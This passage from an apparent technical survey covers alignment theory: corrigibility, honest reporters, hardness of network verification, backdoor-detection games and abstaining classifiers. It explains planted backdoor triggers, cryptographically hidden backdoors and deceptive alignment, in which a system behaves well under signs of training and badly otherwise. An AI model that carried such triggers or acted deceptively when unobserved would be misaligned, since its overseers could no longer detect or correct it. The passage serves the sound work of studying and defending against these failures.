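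Both are right, but about different quantities. A bound on the total number of bits still applies to learning from text, but those bits don't have to come from new human judgements, which are the expensive part. Text may not contain the right bits, though. It could teach a model what people say they value without determining what they would endorse in situations nobody has written about.

Another reader asked when developers can make D small in practice, perhaps by describing the world through a few well-chosen variables, and the author agreed that this was the right direction. The author also recommends reducing M by aiming for corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown, instead of for all human values. The proposed system has five objectives in strict order of priority, with its ordinary task last.

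The reader doubted that a strict order of objectives would work, because a system that maximises expected value would spend all its effort on tiny improvements to the first objective and never reach the second. The author replied that the four safety objectives only test the next action, for example whether it is reversible, and that only the task objective covers later consequences. The reader accepted the mathematics but pointed out that someone still has to train a system to judge safety only by its next action. Corrigibility is easier to specify because it has few objectives, but that does not necessarily make it easy to learn.

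*Position*, a paper on the complexity of perfect alignment, makes a more explicitly computational claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training language models on people's judgements. According to its "alignment trilemma", no such system can at once closely represent diverse human values, withstand adversarial changes and shifts in its inputs, and keep both data and compute polynomial. Because the last condition covers data and compute together, the trilemma as stated does not establish a computational gap.

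### What a computational gap for honesty would take

Honesty would belong to World 4 if an efficient honest reporter existed, a feasible amount of feedback ruled out every dishonest one, and no efficient training method could find the honest one. Nobody appears to have proved this under standard assumptions or given other strong evidence for it. The impossibility theorem concerns feedback that fails to rule out a dishonest agent. The ELK report comes closer because it suggests that good labels may require too much compute, but it only describes a scenario and doesn't prove a lower bound.

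Solving the information problem could still leave a computational one. Suppose someone proved that the honest reporter is the fastest of all those that fit the feedback. That fact and the feedback would together identify it, and a learner with unlimited computation could find it by checking every candidate, but an ordinary learner might not be able to. Finding any small circuit that fits given data is often hard, and finding the fastest one is unlikely to be easier. It is unknown whether gradient descent would get close enough.

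One could also try to use cryptography to construct a case where honesty is learnable in principle but computationally hard to train, as Degwekar and colleagues did for robustness. The predictor would store the diamond's location in encrypted form, and a reliable source would provide labels even for cases that would fool people. A reporter that saw only the encrypted location could not learn to read it, even though the labels could determine the key. But if the predictor never decrypts the location, it is doubtful that it knows where the diamond is. If it does decrypt it, the key is in its weights and the location appears in its internal state, where a reporter could find it. The designer of the robustness tasks keeps the secret from the learner, but here the developers own the network that contains the secret, so the network's computation would have to be disguised even from someone who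 can inspect every weight.

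## Checking a model or an input instead of learning a safe model

Developers who can't train a model to be safe on every input could instead prove that a finished model is safe on some region of inputs, examine inputs as they arrive, or let the model decline to answer. These options provide weaker guarantees than a robust or honest model would, so they might be feasible when training such a model is not.

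### Proving that a network never errs

Exact verification determines whether any input in a given region makes a network break a given rule. For robustness, the region contains all the allowed perturbations of one image, and the rule is that the label stays the same. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is as hard as satisfiability (SAT), and therefore NP-hard, for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs.

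The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for this clause

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to violate the clause. Otherwise it is 1. The network then adds these values for all n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the whole formula.

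Inputs between 0 and 1 could spoil this, so the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for every input x and requires the result to be 0, which happens only at 0 and 1. (The formula that Katz and colleagues printed for this step also accepts 0.5, but this replacement repairs the proof.)

The result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Once a verifier has fixed which units output zero, the remaining problem is linear and quick to solve. With 300 units there are about 10^90 combinations to try, but Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the units. They proved several properties of 45 networks of this size, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property is that the network always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far enough away.

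Some of those early checks took days, and a few never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now solve all 186 checks on the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per check.

Image classifiers are still difficult to verify. One of the competition's organisers trained six of them with methods meant to make verification easier, then ran 60,000 robustness checks with the tool that later won. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 checks were unfinished, including 14% of those for one network. The best tool solved 63% of a sample of 60 of these checks, chosen to include many hard ones. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

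Training networks to be easy to verify also makes them less robust. At the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks was provably robust on 35.5% of test images, whereas the best adversarially trained networks withstand known attacks on more than 70%. Only about 1% of the checks on this network ran out of time, so the low figure is due to the network rather than the verifier.

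A proof of this kind covers only inputs close to one image. It also requires stating the safety property as constraints on inputs and outputs, which nobody knows how to do for honesty.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

It may be easier to judge a single input that a model has just received. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this for backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

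1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function and draw more random inputs, and must say which pair it is.

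The defender gets an input to judge because earlier work had used cryptography to hide backdoors from anyone who has only the model.

The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose the f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on another random input. Either way, the defender would see a function from the class and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so even unlimited computing power would not help to tell the two cases apart.

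When the trigger is chosen after f, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε is the altered share of inputs. No defender can guarantee a probability above the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and 1/2, the probability of winning by guessing. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−6), the best guarantee is therefore between 98.5% and 99.95%. For ε = 1/1,000 and the same d, the defender can guarantee hardly more than guessing would. Defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/d.

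It fails for larger ε, for example, when f assigns random labels to d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the attacker flips the trigger's label, the result is another random labelling, so nothing shows that it was altered.

The successful defender learns the function again from samples:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the given function.
2. Learn a new function from these examples, and note its prediction for the suspicious input.
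3. Repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function.

For ε = 10^(−6), each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. If the given function is the altered one, f*, at least four samples in five contain no altered input, so their labels match f's. Because the trigger was chosen at random, a function learned from such a sample will usually agree with f on the trigger. f* gives the opposite answer, so its disagreement with the vote reveals the alteration. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate, but more of the samples would contain altered inputs.

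### Defence without learning

The general version of this detector takes exponential time because it uses a slow prediction method. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below some polynomially small threshold.

The reverse is false, because defence can be feasible even when learning is computationally hard. Christiano and colleagues proved this with 2^n functions that read their outputs from a huge shared table of random bits. A polynomial number of examples is enough to identify one of the functions, but no efficient learner can do it. Defence is easy because any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f.

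This example is almost a trick, so Christiano and colleagues added a version in which each function may have one exceptional input, written into its description. The attacker can now plant a trigger, and the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception. Both versions assume that every program can consult the random table. They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table if one-way functions exist.

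Even so, the game starts from a good model f. If the computational gap keeps developers from training one, a detector doesn't supply it.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A tree reads one bit of the input at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k bits receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. The defender only has to raise the alarm if the input reaches a very deep leaf.

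Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is just below 10^(−10), and the defender should fail at most 1% of the time. The alarm then goes off at 17 questions or more:

- **Ordinary inputs rarely set it off.** A leaf that deep receives fewer than one input in 100,000. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs.
- **Triggers usually do.** Consider the inputs that reach the trigger's leaf in both f and f*. The two trees disagree on all of them, so they make up at most a share ε of all inputs. If the trigger's path has j questions in f and k in f*, their share is at least 2^(−(j+k)), so j + k must be at least 34. Since the trigger is a random input for f, j is at most 16 with probability above 99%. That leaves at least 18 questions for f*.

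A tree must test many conditions to single out a rare input. The check takes as long as running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone. Efficient algorithms exist for learners that can choose their own inputs, as a defender who holds the tree can, but they are much slower than looking at one leaf.

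Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it examines how a function arrives at its answer. Such defences are harder to find for other classes. In Boolean formulas, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss a trigger. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from "the last two bits are both 1" on only one input, although on random inputs every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time. Simplifying the formula would reveal the trigger, so a better defence might begin by doing that.

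Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a cryptographic method of disguising programs exist. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some specially constructed language models have no efficient filter for harmful prompts.

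### From planted triggers to deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because backdoors resemble deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are missing. The function f stands for a fully cooperative system, f* for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive system misbehaves.

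The comparison is weak because the game's trigger is random. Relearning works in the game because the trigger is chosen regardless of what is hard for the class to learn. In a deceptive system, the misbehaviour would come from training itself, so training a new model on similar data might reproduce it. A mechanistic check could avoid this problem, for instance by identifying the part of the network that detects training, but there are few examples of such checks so far.

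Developers also have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they have the training data and a record of the whole training process. The impossibility result for circuits depends on withholding this kind of information from the defender, who could easily spot the trigger with the attacker's secret key. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic disguise that the proof requires, although trained networks are hard to understand even without it.

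### Learning when to abstain

A classifier could also abstain when the correct label is uncertain. One natural rule is to abstain whenever two classifiers in the class both fit the training data but disagree on the new input. If the right classifier is in the class, this rule never gives a wrong answer, but it may rarely give any answer. For example, suppose each classifier labels the points in one interval of a line positive and all others negative, and every training example is negative. A tiny interval around any new point fits the data, and so does a tiny interval elsewhere, so the rule abstains on every new point.

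Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by judging new inputs in batches. An adversary may choose these inputs freely, with no limit on how far they are from the training data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Collect n new inputs without labels.
3. Find a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining new inputs as possible.
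4. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 3. Otherwise stop, and let h label the remaining inputs.

In the interval example, the algorithm now rejects a gap between training points only if many new points fall in it. It labels a few isolated new points negative, at the risk of a few errors.

Step 3 takes one call to an ordinary learner that minimises errors on labelled data. The learner receives the training examples with h's labels and the remaining new inputs with the opposite of h's labels. Each training example appears enough times that one error on it counts for more than errors on all the new inputs combined. Because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, there are at most 1/ε rounds.

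When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining inputs. If h were wrong on more, the right classifier would be a suitable c, because it agrees with h on the training examples, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects other inputs from the same distribution.

With high probability, both shares are at most about

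ε = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ).

For d = 10 and a million examples, this is 2%, and the algorithm needs at most 48 rounds. Even if the adversary wrote the whole batch, h mislabels at most 2% of it. If the adversary altered only some inputs, the unaltered inputs that are wrongly rejected make up at most another 2% of the batch.

The main drawback is that nothing limits how many of the altered inputs the algorithm rejects. An adversary who replaces the whole batch may get no answers at all. The method also needs more data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the number of labelled examples and the size of the batch must both grow as d/ε², whereas ordinary learning with correct labels needs about d/ε examples. At ε = 1%, that is 100 times as many. When label errors mean that even the best classifier is wrong on 1% of examples, no method can guarantee a rate of errors and rejections much below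 10%.

The classifier generally has to judge inputs in batches, as the follow-up *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) also stresses. If it fixes in advance which inputs it will reject, an adversary who finds one mistake can submit that input repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated such an adversary on handwritten letters, and a variant of their algorithm rejected mostly the repeated inputs. Judging inputs in batches suits a website that reviews each day's uploads overnight, but not a system that must react immediately.

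Abstaining does not make the cryptographic tasks efficiently solvable. In the task built from a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code, an altered example of class 1 looks just like an ordinary example of class 0 to anyone without the key. An efficient method that answers "0" on 96% of ordinary class 0 examples will therefore also wrongly answer "0" on about 96% of the altered class 1 examples. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the set of candidate classifiers to contain the right one. The search in step 3 then amounts to finding the key, so the "ordinary" learner it calls can't be efficient.

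Abstention is more promising when the obstacle is missing information. In the diamond example, the honest reporter and the human simulator disagree only on videos that would fool people. The learner can't tell which reporter is honest, but the theorem still guarantees few wrong answers on a batch of new videos if the class of possible reporters contains the honest one, the training labels are correct, and there are enough examples.

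However, the system might refuse to answer on nearly all the videos that people can't judge for themselves, where they most need an honest report. A large neural network would also require an enormous number of examples, because the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. For such a network, gradient descent could only approximate the search in step 3.
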